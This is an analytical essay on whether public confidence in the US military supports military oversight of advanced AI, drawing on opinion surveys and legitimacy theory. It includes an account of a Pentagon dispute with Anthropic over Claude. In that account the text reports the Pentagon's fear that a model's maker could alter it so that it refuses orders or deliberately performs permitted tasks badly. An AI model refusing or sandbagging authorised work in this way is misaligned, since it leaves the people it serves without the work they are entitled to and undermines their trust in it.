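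Feaver also has in mind how little most Americans know about the military they praise. They see flyovers at football games and many recruitment ads, which probably raise support without deepening understanding. Few want to join. Feaver took the title of his book from this attitude, which he paraphrased to the Sanford School as "I'm glad you're doing it so I don't have to do it."

But 72 per cent is a large majority, and Golby and Feaver found it with a question designed to let people admit their doubts. They do not claim that social pressure is the most important cause of confidence. The support can therefore be called "hollow" more because it is unstable and poorly informed than because many people would privately withdraw it. Stability matters a great deal to an argument about who should govern AI, because Congress would be creating an institution meant to last for decades.

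### Staying out of domestic life and politics

Feaver's six causes are mostly reasons to admire the military. *Self-Interest Well Understood*, an article in the journal Daedalus, adds that American confidence rose partly because the public had little fear that the military would abuse its power at home. It attributes this lack of fear to the forces' smaller presence in domestic life after the Second World War and to the apolitical culture they carefully cultivated after Vietnam. The article also credits the volunteer force that replaced the draft, which the public came to regard as competent, fair and accountable.

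For much of American history, people admired the citizens who took up arms in a crisis but were wary of the professional army. According to the Daedalus account, they could stop worrying about a permanent professional force once it worked mostly overseas and its officers kept out of party politics. This is an interpretation of several decades of history, and no experiment has isolated the effect the way Golby and Feaver isolated social pressure. But some survey evidence supports it. When the Reagan Institute (2022) asked Americans what had reduced their confidence in the military, the most common answer was that its leadership had become too political. About 62 per cent said so, including 60 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans.

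That apparent agreement hides a disagreement about what counts as political. Feaver finds that people tend to call the military politicised when it sides with the other party and to see nothing wrong when it sides with their own. *Thanks For Your Service, Peter Feaver* (Saideman, 2024), a review of the book by another scholar of civil-military relations, draws the same lesson and adds that the public knows and cares little about the norms that scholars want to protect. A military that took on political work would therefore lose the confidence of whichever party disliked its decisions, but would be unlikely to lose everyone's at once.

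Research on the use of troops at home suggests the same thing. In the summer of 2020, Lindsay Cohn and two colleagues asked about 1,200 Americans to judge imaginary government responses to a hurricane, a terrorist car bomb threat, a disease outbreak and two political protests, one on the left and one on the right (LSE, *The American public are skeptical of using the military*, 2024). The researchers randomly varied who responded, whether the responders were armed and whether they were keeping order or delivering supplies. *Domestic Policing Deployment and Public Trust in the Military* (Cohn, 2024) reports that people generally preferred the police or the National Guard, the part-time force that state governors normally command, to the regular military. The preference was strongest for protests and almost disappeared for the car bomb. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to use troops.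 Cohn predicted that domestic deployments would widen the gap between the parties but not cause a general collapse of trust.

In June 2025 Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles, and by October he had also ordered it to Washington, Memphis, Chicago and Portland. Axios' *Trump's use of National Guard in U.S. cities unpopular with Americans* (2025) reported that most Americans opposed his use of the military at home in polls that month. The finding may depend on the question asked, because the Reagan Institute's 2025 survey found support for using the Guard in cities, according to NGAUS, the National Guard's association. Just Security's *A Year Later* (2026) noted that the Washington deployment was still under way a year after the first troops reached Los Angeles.

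The gap between the parties is now very wide, as Cohn predicted, but the deployments may not be the main reason. Gallup had already recorded the sharp fall in Democratic confidence by June 2025, when the first deployment had barely begun. Trump had been dismissing senior officers since that February, starting with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General C. Q. Brown. These polls cannot separate the effects of the deployments, the dismissals, the war with Iran and the change of president.

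### Tunisia and Israel

Most of this evidence is American, and Feaver calls for studies in other countries. Evidence from Tunisia suggests that high stated confidence does not require performance. The Tunisian army is small and has never fought a war, apart from a brief clash with French forces in 1961, yet large majorities say they support it. It was largely absent from public life under the dictators who ruled until 2011. During that year's uprising, it gained credit for refusing an order to fire on protesters, but according to Koehler and colleagues, the president never gave that order. An army's reputation for restraint can thus be based on a false story, although the Tunisian army did stay out of government afterwards.

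Unlike the United States, Israel has conscription and frequent wars close to home. In *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a review of Feaver's book published by INSS, the Israeli scholar Kobi Michael judges that belief in the military's professional ethics, especially compared with those of politicians, supports confidence in Israel too. Personal connection must work differently there, since far more families have someone in uniform. Michael thinks some of Feaver's conclusions apply to democracies in general, but this is an expert opinion that the review doesn't test. The Tunisian surveys are stronger evidence, and they suggest that public pressure and loyalty to the party in power affect answers outside the United States, perhaps more than within it.

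### The consequence for premise 2

Premise 2 is at best partly true. Americans believe the military is competent and ethical, and those beliefs are relevant to whether it deserves trust. But the beliefs respond only weakly to events, and party loyalty and social pressure would produce high confidence in a military whether or not it was trustworthy. None of the surveys cleanly separates the effects of these causes, so nobody can say how much of the 61 per cent is well founded.

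The Daedalus account also poses a problem for the argument that public trust qualifies the military to govern AI. If people trust the military partly because it does not govern them, giving it a governing role would remove one cause of that trust. Each decision it made as an overseer of AI would benefit some people at home and hurt others, and the political parties would soon take sides. The military would then gradually lose the confidence that had justified its appointment. This problem would be smaller if the military only guarded AI systems, and smaller still if it only bought them.

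Confidence might still survive. Cohn's respondents accepted sending troops to deal with a car bomb almost as readily as sending police, so people who regard advanced AI as a security threat might not object to military oversight. Confidence is also high in many autocracies, including some where officers have great political power, but people there have reason to give pollsters a safe answer. In Egypt, government employees have overstated their support for President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, a former general, according to research cited by Koehler and colleagues.

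An advocate of military leadership could reply that enough of this confidence is well founded. Most Americans still trusted the military when Golby and Feaver let them answer in secret, and most believe that it faces consequences for its mistakes. Some evidence also suggests that this trust carries over to civilian work. In *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period*, Espinoza (2025) showed some Americans an announcement that officials were recruiting veterans to help run the 2024 elections. Those who read it expected less fraud and worried less about voters' safety. If veterans can reassure people about something as partisan as an election, competence and integrity may count for more than staying out of politics.

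However, the experiment supports a more modest proposal, in which a civilian AI regulator could hire former officers and benefit from their reputation without putting the Pentagon in charge. The veterans in the announcement had likewise left the military and would work for civilian election officials, with no power to decide the result. The reply also makes the polls less important, because if the case for military leadership is that the armed forces are competent and ethical, their record is better evidence than public opinion, which has changed little after some of their worst failures. Saideman quotes Feaver as advising the military to be "trustworthy, not simply trusted".

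## Whether confidence in the military extends to advanced AI

The third premise is that confidence in the military extends to AI. Testing this requires survey questions that mention both the military and AI, so general polls about the armed forces are not enough. Pollsters have asked few such questions, and most concern only one of the roles a military could play.

### Building AI

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports an online survey of 2,000 Americans that YouGov conducted in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents rated their confidence in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". For the US military, 49 per cent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Only university researchers scored higher, at 50 per cent. Technology companies had 44 per cent, and the intelligence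 agencies were also slightly behind the military.

This was a weaker endorsement than the military usually received. In Gallup's polls of that period, roughly three in four Americans had high confidence in the armed forces, even though Gallup's "quite a lot" is, if anything, a harder answer to give than "a fair amount". The military was 40 points ahead of large technology companies when Gallup first listed them in 2020, but only 5 points ahead of the technology industry on developing AI. Even that lead may be due to chance. Each respondent rated five of the 15 organisations, so only about 670 people rated the military, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. One plausible reason for the smaller lead is that people thought the companies knew more about AI.

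Zhang and Dafoe asked a second question, about confidence in organisations to "manage the development and use of AI". The choices did not include the military or the NSA, which now decides which models fall under the US government's voluntary testing scheme. Zhang and Dafoe explain that one of the two questions had seemed inappropriate for some organisations. Forty-one per cent of respondents had confidence in technology companies and 26 per cent in the federal government.

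This gap is easy to miss because the summary of the results combines the two questions and gives the military 49 per cent for developing and managing AI. An earlier report on the same survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford research group that conducted it, also combines the answers and mentions this only in a footnote. The 49 per cent is evidence about trust in the military to build AI, not to oversee it.

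The survey also described much less capable technology than today's. Before answering, respondents read that AI was already used for tasks such as translating languages, blocking spam and playing computer games. Someone who trusted the military to develop that sort of software might hesitate to trust it with systems that can do a professional's work for a day or more. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, 31 per cent of respondents supported developing machines that could outperform the typical person at almost every economically relevant task, while 27 per cent were opposed. The survey did not ask who should build such machines.

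Zhang and Dafoe found that people who had more confidence in government bodies, companies or international organisations to develop AI were no more likely to support its development, after allowing for age, education and other characteristics. Earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the institutions responsible were more likely to accept the technology. Zhang and Dafoe call their analysis exploratory, and it covers government bodies as a group, so it could have missed a smaller effect of trust in the military alone.

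The researchers who would build advanced AI are warier of the military than the public is. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, published in 2021, Zhang, Dafoe and four colleagues found low trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest and high trust in scientific and international organisations. This distrust doesn't necessarily stop researchers from accepting military funding. In a smaller survey of American AI professionals, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects.

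### Governing AI

The main evidence that people would trust the military to oversee AI comes from a 2023 study of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG. It found that 77 per cent of people had at least moderate confidence in defence forces to develop and use AI, and 76 per cent to regulate it. In Australia, around 80 per cent had at least moderate confidence in defence forces, level with national universities and international research organisations, while 37 per cent had little or no confidence in technology companies.

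As with Gallup's polls, the level of confidence depends heavily on whether the middle answer is counted. Across the 17 countries, only 49 per cent of respondents had high or complete confidence in defence forces to develop and use AI, and 47 per cent to regulate it. More than a quarter had moderate confidence.

The figures for developing and regulating AI are also suspiciously close, given that developing it takes engineers and regulating it takes people more like judges. It seems more likely that many respondents had not thought about the difference and were reporting a general impression of the armed forces than that they trust defence forces equally with both tasks. If so, the survey shows that people still admire the military when AI is mentioned, which is not enough to support premise 3. The successor study of 2025 covered 47 countries but no longer listed defence forces, so it cannot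 show whether the result has held since chatbots became common.

In a more recent survey, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 American adults about advanced AI specifically. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which ran in March and April 2025. Support for oversight was strong. Asked how important it was that a responsible body monitor systems at least as capable as humans, 78 per cent chose 6 or higher on a ten-point scale, including 48 per cent who chose 10.

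RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a particular arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

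The survey did not offer the military as an option, so it is hard to tell what its supporters chose instead. Some may have chosen the US government, and others a public-private partnership, which resembles how the Pentagon buys most of its technology. People who see AI as a contest with China seem likely to support a military programme. For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on the ten-point scale, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 14 per cent. But the wish for strong oversight was linked more to international arrangements than to national ones. For each extra point of importance that people attached to monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for the US government.

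One poll did compare trust in the military with trust in other possible decision-makers on AI. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 14 per cent trusted the military most on AI decisions, the same share as chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22 per cent, and 25 per cent were not sure whom to trust.

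| Survey | Task in the question | Was the military an option? | Result for the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | Develop AI | Yes | 49% had at least a fair amount of confidence |
| Zhang and Dafoe, US, 2018 | Manage AI | No | None |
| University of Queensland and KPMG, 17 countries, published 2023 | Develop and use AI | Yes | 77% had at least moderate confidence, 49% high or complete |
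| University of Queensland and KPMG, 17 countries, published 2023 | Regulate AI | Yes | 76% had at least moderate confidence, 47% high or complete |
| Sargent and colleagues, US, 2025 | Manage and operate increasingly capable AI | No | None |
| ITIF, US, 2026 | Make decisions on AI | Yes | 14% trusted it most |

The 14 per cent of Americans who chose the military in the one poll that asked for a single favourite do not contradict the higher figures from ratings. A person can express some confidence in the military, in universities and in an ethics board when rating each in turn, and may still name the ethics board as the favourite. Ratings show whether people would tolerate the military in a leading role, but not whether they would prefer it there. An advocate who wants to give the military power over AI because the public trusts it more than the alternatives therefore needs evidence from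 polls that ask people to choose.

Many people have no settled view. In a 2018 survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. The most common answer was "none of the above" in RAND's survey and "not sure" in ITIF's. A vivid event or a popular president could shift such opinion far in either direction.

### What people would let the military do with AI

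A government could also cite public support for the military's own use of AI, which bears on the role of customer. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 people by the polling company Ipsos in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a seven-point scale. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much of the decision the machine made:

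- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying possible targets for future air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack, based on live data from a battle
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the machine took over more of the decision. The last use had the least support in every country. Jungherr and colleagues describe the public as "conditionally permissive", meaning people accept many military uses of AI but are uneasy mainly about machines that kill without a human decision.

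Support for military AI depended most on what people thought of AI in general. Those who expected it to benefit society were the most willing to let the military use it, followed by those with hawkish views on the use of force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as necessary in a dangerous world.

The survey did not measure confidence in the armed forces. Its closest question was whether people trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world. Americans and Britons who trusted the United States were more supportive of military AI, which suggests that some trust carries over from a country to its weapons. But a person's opinion of AI mattered more. If that is also true of confidence in the military, support for a military AI programme would rise or fall with people's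 experience of AI at work and at home, which the military cannot control.

None of the six uses involved surveillance of the country's own citizens, which ITIF's poll did cover. In that poll, 54 per cent of Americans thought mass surveillance with AI too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30 per cent considered it necessary for safety. ITIF's results on weapons were close to those of Jungherr and colleagues. Seventy-nine per cent wanted a human always to make the final decision before lethal force is used, and 75 per cent thought AI not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight. Only 21 per cent favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. About half wanted the country to research such weapons but not deploy them, and 13 per cent opposed even the research.

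Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance were also the two subjects on which the Pentagon was then quarrelling with one of its main suppliers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its Claude models had already spread through the armed forces, largely via Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software the military uses widely. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic's terms of use did not allow, and the disagreement became public in January 2026. Anthropic was willing to allow most military work but insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or to operate fully autonomous weapons.

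The limits allowed broad military use of Claude. In a June 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about a strike that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed either of its lines. The company's objection to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves did not extend to software that helps people choose targets.

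In principle, the two positions differed only over uses that the law permits but Anthropic forbids, but in practice they also differed over who would decide. Under the department's terms, its own lawyers would initially judge whether a use was lawful, and the supplier would have no say. Under Anthropic's terms, a private company could refuse a use that Congress and the courts allowed.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have that power. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, urged Anthropic to "cross the Rubicon" and let the department decide how it used the technology. There was also a practical worry. A rifle works the same way whatever its maker thinks of the war, but the company that trains an AI model can change its behaviour in the next version. The forces that depend on the model may not notice until it refuses an order or performs a task badly.

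Anthropic feared that the government would use its products for mass surveillance or to arm autonomous drones, and Amodei refused to give way. Huamani (2026) recounts in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that in late February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work.

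Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. It has won in one and lost in the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March. She wrote that punishing the company for bringing public attention to the government's position was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", referring to the US constitutional protection of free speech. On 27 August she struck the designation down (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

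The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law on risks in what the government buys. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges did not want to make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to Huamani, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform national security tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract.

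The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand, but they describe the same events very differently. Lin saw the government as retaliating against a critic that posed no real danger, while Katsas thought the military had grounds to worry about a supplier that disagreed with it. Katsas's conclusion is more limited, because the military's fear could be reasonable even if it was wrong, and his court did not have to find that Anthropic had ever planned any sabotage.

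Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that if the decision stands, other American firms risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

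Two commentators in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, think Anthropic has a reasonable chance. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law, when Congress's own words point to different threats from the one the Pentagon alleged. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) notes that the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and expects it to rehear this one. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November.

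The Pentagon may keep removing Claude and excluding it from defence work. By early October, the department had told reporters it no longer used Anthropic's products, including in Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets.

### What the public made of it

Morning Consult conducted its poll for ITIF in the last days before the designation, when the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic but not yet punished it. Asked to choose between two positions, 53 per cent of respondents said private AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, "including banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons", while 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access to ensure national security. In a separate question, 67 per cent agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits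 on the use of their products even if the government disagrees.

The wording probably helped Anthropic. The first option mentioned the two uses of AI that Americans like least, so some people may have chosen it to reject surveillance and killer robots, with little thought about the rights of companies. The second option used the phrase "full access", although the Pentagon had asked for access for all *lawful* purposes. Leaving out "lawful" could matter because 70 per cent of respondents believed that monitoring Americans with AI and without a warrant violates the Constitution, and someone who believes this might think that a limit to lawful uses already rules it out. On the other hand, only the second option included a justification, "to ensure national security". Anthropic's lead was 24 points, so fairer wording would probably have narrowed it without reversing it.

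Only 12 per cent of respondents had heard a lot about the dispute, while 56 per cent had heard not much or nothing. Among those aware of it, 50 per cent thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach that set a dangerous precedent, and 35 per cent thought it was necessary for national security. ITIF's list of main findings gives these figures as 47 and 29 per cent, apparently for all respondents. Forty-five per cent opposed emergency laws that would force AI companies to comply, and 35 per cent supported them.

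These answers are surprising because the military is far more popular than large technology companies in the United States. If confidence in an institution carried over to its demands, most people should have sided with the Pentagon.

### The military or its political leaders

The result has two obvious explanations. People may trust the military to do its work but not want it to use AI without limits. Or they may have been judging Trump and Hegseth, the politicians who led the quarrel, and would have answered differently if a general had made the same request. The first explanation would count directly against premise 3. If the second is right, an advocate could still argue that people trust the armed forces with AI and distrust only the politicians who currently direct them.

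Republicans have about twice as much confidence in the military as Democrats, and they also support the president. If either attitude determined what people would let the military do with AI, the parties should be far apart on every question, so comparing them offers a rough test. In the table below, the first row is from Gallup (June 2026) and the other rows are from ITIF.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
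|---|---|---|
| High confidence in the military | 42% | 88% |
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 81% | 81% |
| AI is not reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without oversight | 77% | 73% |
| The US should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 16% | 35% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict the use of their technology | 58% | 43% |
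| Penalising Anthropic is overreach (those aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% |
| The government should use emergency laws to make companies comply | 28% | 54% |

The parties do not differ on human control over lethal force, even though their confidence in the military differs by 46 points. Most Republicans trust the armed forces and like the commander-in-chief, but do not want a machine to make the final decision to kill. This is the best evidence that confidence in the military does not extend to every use of AI.

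The partisan gap appears in questions about the government's power over companies, and it is widest on emergency laws, which most Republicans support and most Democrats oppose. Opinion of the administration probably did shape these answers, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Among Republicans who knew about the dispute, only 44 per cent thought penalising Anthropic was necessary, and 39 per cent called it overreach. A president's supporters are rarely so divided over one of his disputes. Opinion of the administration also cannot explain why autonomous killing received the least support in the other eight countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, or why only about half of Americans trusted the military to develop AI in 2018, before Hegseth joined the government.

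Some people may object to certain uses of AI whoever is responsible for them. In an ITIF survey, 54 per cent of respondents were very concerned about AI that tracks people's online activity without their knowledge. ITIF did not specify who would do the tracking. The share was almost the same, 53 per cent, when the question was about mass surveillance of Americans by the government. This suggests that a more trusted institution could not make such surveillance acceptable just by taking it over.

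A survey experiment could largely settle whether people object to who makes a demand for AI or to how the AI would be used. Researchers would randomly vary whether the demand came from a general, the defence secretary, the president or a civilian regulator, and whether it concerned surveillance, autonomous weapons or logistics. If people accepted a demand from the general but rejected the same one from the defence secretary, they would be objecting to the politicians. Rejecting surveillance whoever asked for it would point to the use instead. ITIF asked everyone about "the military" and about one real dispute, so its poll cannot separate the two objections.

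If the second explanation is right, Americans trust officers with AI and rejected only the demands of Trump and Hegseth. That would help an advocate less than it seems to, because in a democracy politicians would still give the orders to any military AI programme. The public would be trusting officers who do not have the final say, and it has already rejected demands from the politicians who do when they asked for more than it wanted to allow.

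## Whether being trusted gives an institution the right to govern

According to premise 4, being trusted gives an institution some authority to govern. Polls alone cannot establish this. Even if every American trusted the military to oversee AI, a company that disagreed with one of the military's decisions could still ask why it had to obey.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

The German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. He held that authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). The belief can come from tradition, from a ruler's charisma or from trust that the system follows the law. Pollsters can measure this perceived legitimacy, at least roughly.

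Normative legitimacy is the right to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it by reference to "some benchmark of acceptability or justification of political power or authority", and philosophers disagree about the benchmark. John Locke's was the consent of the governed. Jean-Jacques Rousseau required citizens to take part in making the laws, and John Rawls required a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. David Hume based legitimacy on the benefits of having a government. A popular tyrant has perceived legitimacy but doesn't meet most of these benchmarks.

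Confidence in the military is neither kind of legitimacy. Someone can be sure that the military would win a war without believing that it has a right to give civilians orders. An advocate of premise 4 therefore has to show that people who have confidence in the military also believe it has a right to govern, and that their belief gives it that right.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who wrote mainly about the European Union, distinguished two kinds of democratic legitimacy. Citizens should obey decisions because they had a part in making them (input legitimacy) or because the decisions solve problems they share (output legitimacy). A high score in a confidence poll provides neither kind, because the respondents have not decided anything and the military, which has hardly begun to oversee advanced AI, has few results to show.

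The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, objects to treating more trust as a goal in itself. People who trust a swindler would be better off trusting less. She argues that people need well-placed trust, which they give only to those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. To place trust well, they need evidence they can understand and check. If O'Neill is right, confidence in the military supports premise 4 only to the extent that premise 2 is true.

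### The argument at its strongest

The best case for premise 4 starts from what an overseer needs in order to succeed:

1. Oversight of advanced AI works only if people comply with it.
2. People comply more readily with an institution they trust.
3. The public trusts few institutions, and the military is one of them.
4. The military therefore has a claim to the task.

Sargent and colleagues argue that even well-designed oversight may meet resistance if the public distrusts whoever provides it. This is close to the first two steps of the argument, but they do not go on to favour the military.

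The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that being useful can give an authority the right to govern. Under his "service conception", an authority is normally legitimate if people would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a driver who obeys traffic lights crosses a junction more safely than one who judges each gap. AI developers already have reason not to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but a company racing its rivals may judge the danger badly. If an overseer judged it better, and companies obeyed, the overseer would have some legitimate authority under Raz's test. Trust would matter because an authority cannot help people act better if everyone ignores it.

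Raz's test still requires good judgement as well as obedience. A trusted overseer that often misjudged models would lead companies away from what they had reason to do, and it would do so more effectively than a distrusted one.

### Trust and compliance

People who trust institutions are more likely to respect laws and support government policies, according to studies cited in *Across Africa, public trust in key institutions and leaders is weakening*, by the African polling network Afrobarometer. In many countries, low trust goes together with tolerance of tax fraud. This link between trust and compliance should matter most where a regulator cannot watch everyone. An AI regulator could inspect a handful of large laboratories, but it would depend on engineers to report accidents and on users not to run a banned model they had already downloaded.

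The trust of the people being regulated matters more here than the public's. Orders about frontier models would go mainly to a few companies, and the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 had little trust in national militaries. If the overseer should be whoever the regulated people will cooperate with, the researchers' distrust counts against the military.

People also obey governments they do not trust. Nine per cent of Americans have high confidence in Congress, but most of the others still pay the taxes it sets. The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models did not require public trust in the department to take effect in June 2026.

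An advocate might answer that penalties work for a while, but a regulator that the public distrusts can easily lose its budget or powers after the next election. This is plausible, and a reason to care about any overseer's popularity. But the argument helps the military less than its overall trust score suggests, because the party that loses confidence in the military may win the election.

The third step, that the public trusts few institutions, would also support giving power to other trusted groups. Small business ranks above the military on Gallup's list, and Afrobarometer found that 66 per cent of people in Africa trusted religious leaders, while 61 per cent trusted the army. Yet nobody concludes that small business owners or religious leaders should license AI models. If the reason is that they lack the skills, then the case for the military depends mainly on its skills, which are the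 subject of premise 5. Trust could still help to choose among capable bodies, but in ITIF's poll more people chose a scientific or ethics review board than the military.

### From fighting wars to governing

O'Neill points out that people trust others to do particular things. Her example is a schoolteacher whom parents would trust to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Surveys on military rule show how far people make the same distinction with soldiers.

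*Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports on interviews in early 2023 with about 31,000 people in 24 countries, who judged five systems of government separately. A median of 77 per cent thought representative democracy was a good way to run their country, compared with 70 per cent for direct democracy, 58 per cent for rule by experts, 26 per cent for rule by a strong leader whom neither parliament nor the courts could stop, and 15 per cent for military rule.

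At least eight in ten people in the United States and in the European countries surveyed called military rule bad. In the same year, 81 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they had confidence in their armed forces. The figures come from different surveys, but they are so high that most Americans must have held both opinions.

The difference is smaller in Africa but still large. Afrobarometer's *African insights 2024* (2024) reports on face-to-face interviews with 53,444 people in 39 countries between late 2021 and mid-2023. On average, 61 per cent trusted the army "somewhat" or "a lot", and 66 per cent rejected military rule. Those shares add up to 127 per cent, so at least 27 per cent must have done both. However, in the 30 countries that Afrobarometer has followed since 2011, the share who rejected military rule fell from 76 to 65 per cent, and almost all of the drop came between the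 last two rounds of interviews.

*Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world*, from Democracy Digest, reports that nearly a quarter of respondents in the World Values Survey said having the army in charge was good, while only about a tenth called democracy bad. That approval of army rule falls between Pew's figure and the African one.

In a few countries, most people approve of army rule. The table combines Pew survey figures, reported by ThePrint for India and Brewminate for Vietnam, with figures from Africa in Fact's *Familiarity breeds acceptance*. That analysis of Afrobarometer data leaves out people who gave no opinion.

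| Place | Years | Share who approve of army rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 countries (median) | 2023 | 15% | Pew Research Center |
| 39 African countries (average) | 2021–23 | 28% | Africa in Fact |
| Mauritius | 2021–23 | 4% | Africa in Fact |
| Niger | 2021–23 | 50% | Africa in Fact |
| Burkina Faso | 2021–23 | 70% | Africa in Fact |
| Mali | 2021–23 | 76% | Africa in Fact |
| Vietnam | 2017 | 70% | Brewminate |
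| India | 2023 | 72% | ThePrint |

Experience of army rule seems to make it more acceptable. Africa in Fact found that each additional successful coup in a country's history raised the odds of greater approval by about 9 per cent, after allowing for income, education and other differences. Failed coups had no clear effect, which suggests that people get used to soldiers in office rather than to political turmoil. But causation could run the other way, since officers may be more willing to seize power where they expect public support. Some people in Mali may also have said they approved out of fear, because soldiers governed the country at the time of the interviews.

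Coups cannot explain the result in India, where the army has never taken power. Approval of military rule there was already 53 per cent in 2017, according to Scroll.in's *Over 50% Indians believe that autocracy or military rule would be good*. But in 2023 about two-thirds of Indians also approved of a strong leader, roughly eight in ten approved of rule by experts, and a majority approved of representative democracy. In Vietnam, 87 per cent approved of representative democracy and 70 per cent approved of military rule. People who approve of several incompatible systems have not chosen the army over an elected government, and may mean only that they could tolerate military rule.

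These surveys are an imperfect test of premise 4, because overseeing AI is a much smaller power than governing a country. Someone who opposes military rule might still accept officers licensing AI models. The popularity of expert rule also suggests that many people accept unelected decision-makers. Among Americans who thought public health officials had handled COVID-19 well, 59 per cent told Pew Research Center that expert rule was a good system, compared with 35 per cent of those who thought they had handled it badly. People may therefore be more willing to give power to those they think did one job well, although some Americans may have rated the officials highly because they already liked experts.

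Even so, rule by experts was almost four times as popular as rule by the military. If confidence alone made people willing to obey an unelected institution, military rule should have been far more popular. The result is consistent with people deferring to knowledge more readily than to force. That tendency would help the military only if people also regarded it as expert in AI.

### Trust and consent

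Trusting an institution is different from consenting to its rule. In Locke's theory, nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it, and a defender of premise 4 might treat trust as a form of consent. But a patient may trust a surgeon completely and still refuse a particular operation, and the surgeon needs the patient's agreement to perform it. Gallup asks respondents how much confidence they have in the military. It doesn't ask whether they agree to give the military power over AI, and their answers cannot bind them or anyone else.

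Locke also allowed for tacit consent, which people give by living in a country and using its roads and laws. At most, that would be consent to the existing government. Americans do not agree, just by staying in the United States, to let the Pentagon take over a job that Congress never gave it.

When a poll finds that most people trust an institution, that trust also can't count as consent from the minority who don't. For the US military, that minority includes most Democrats. Democracies do bind people who disagree, but through elections and other votes that those people could take part in and may win next time.

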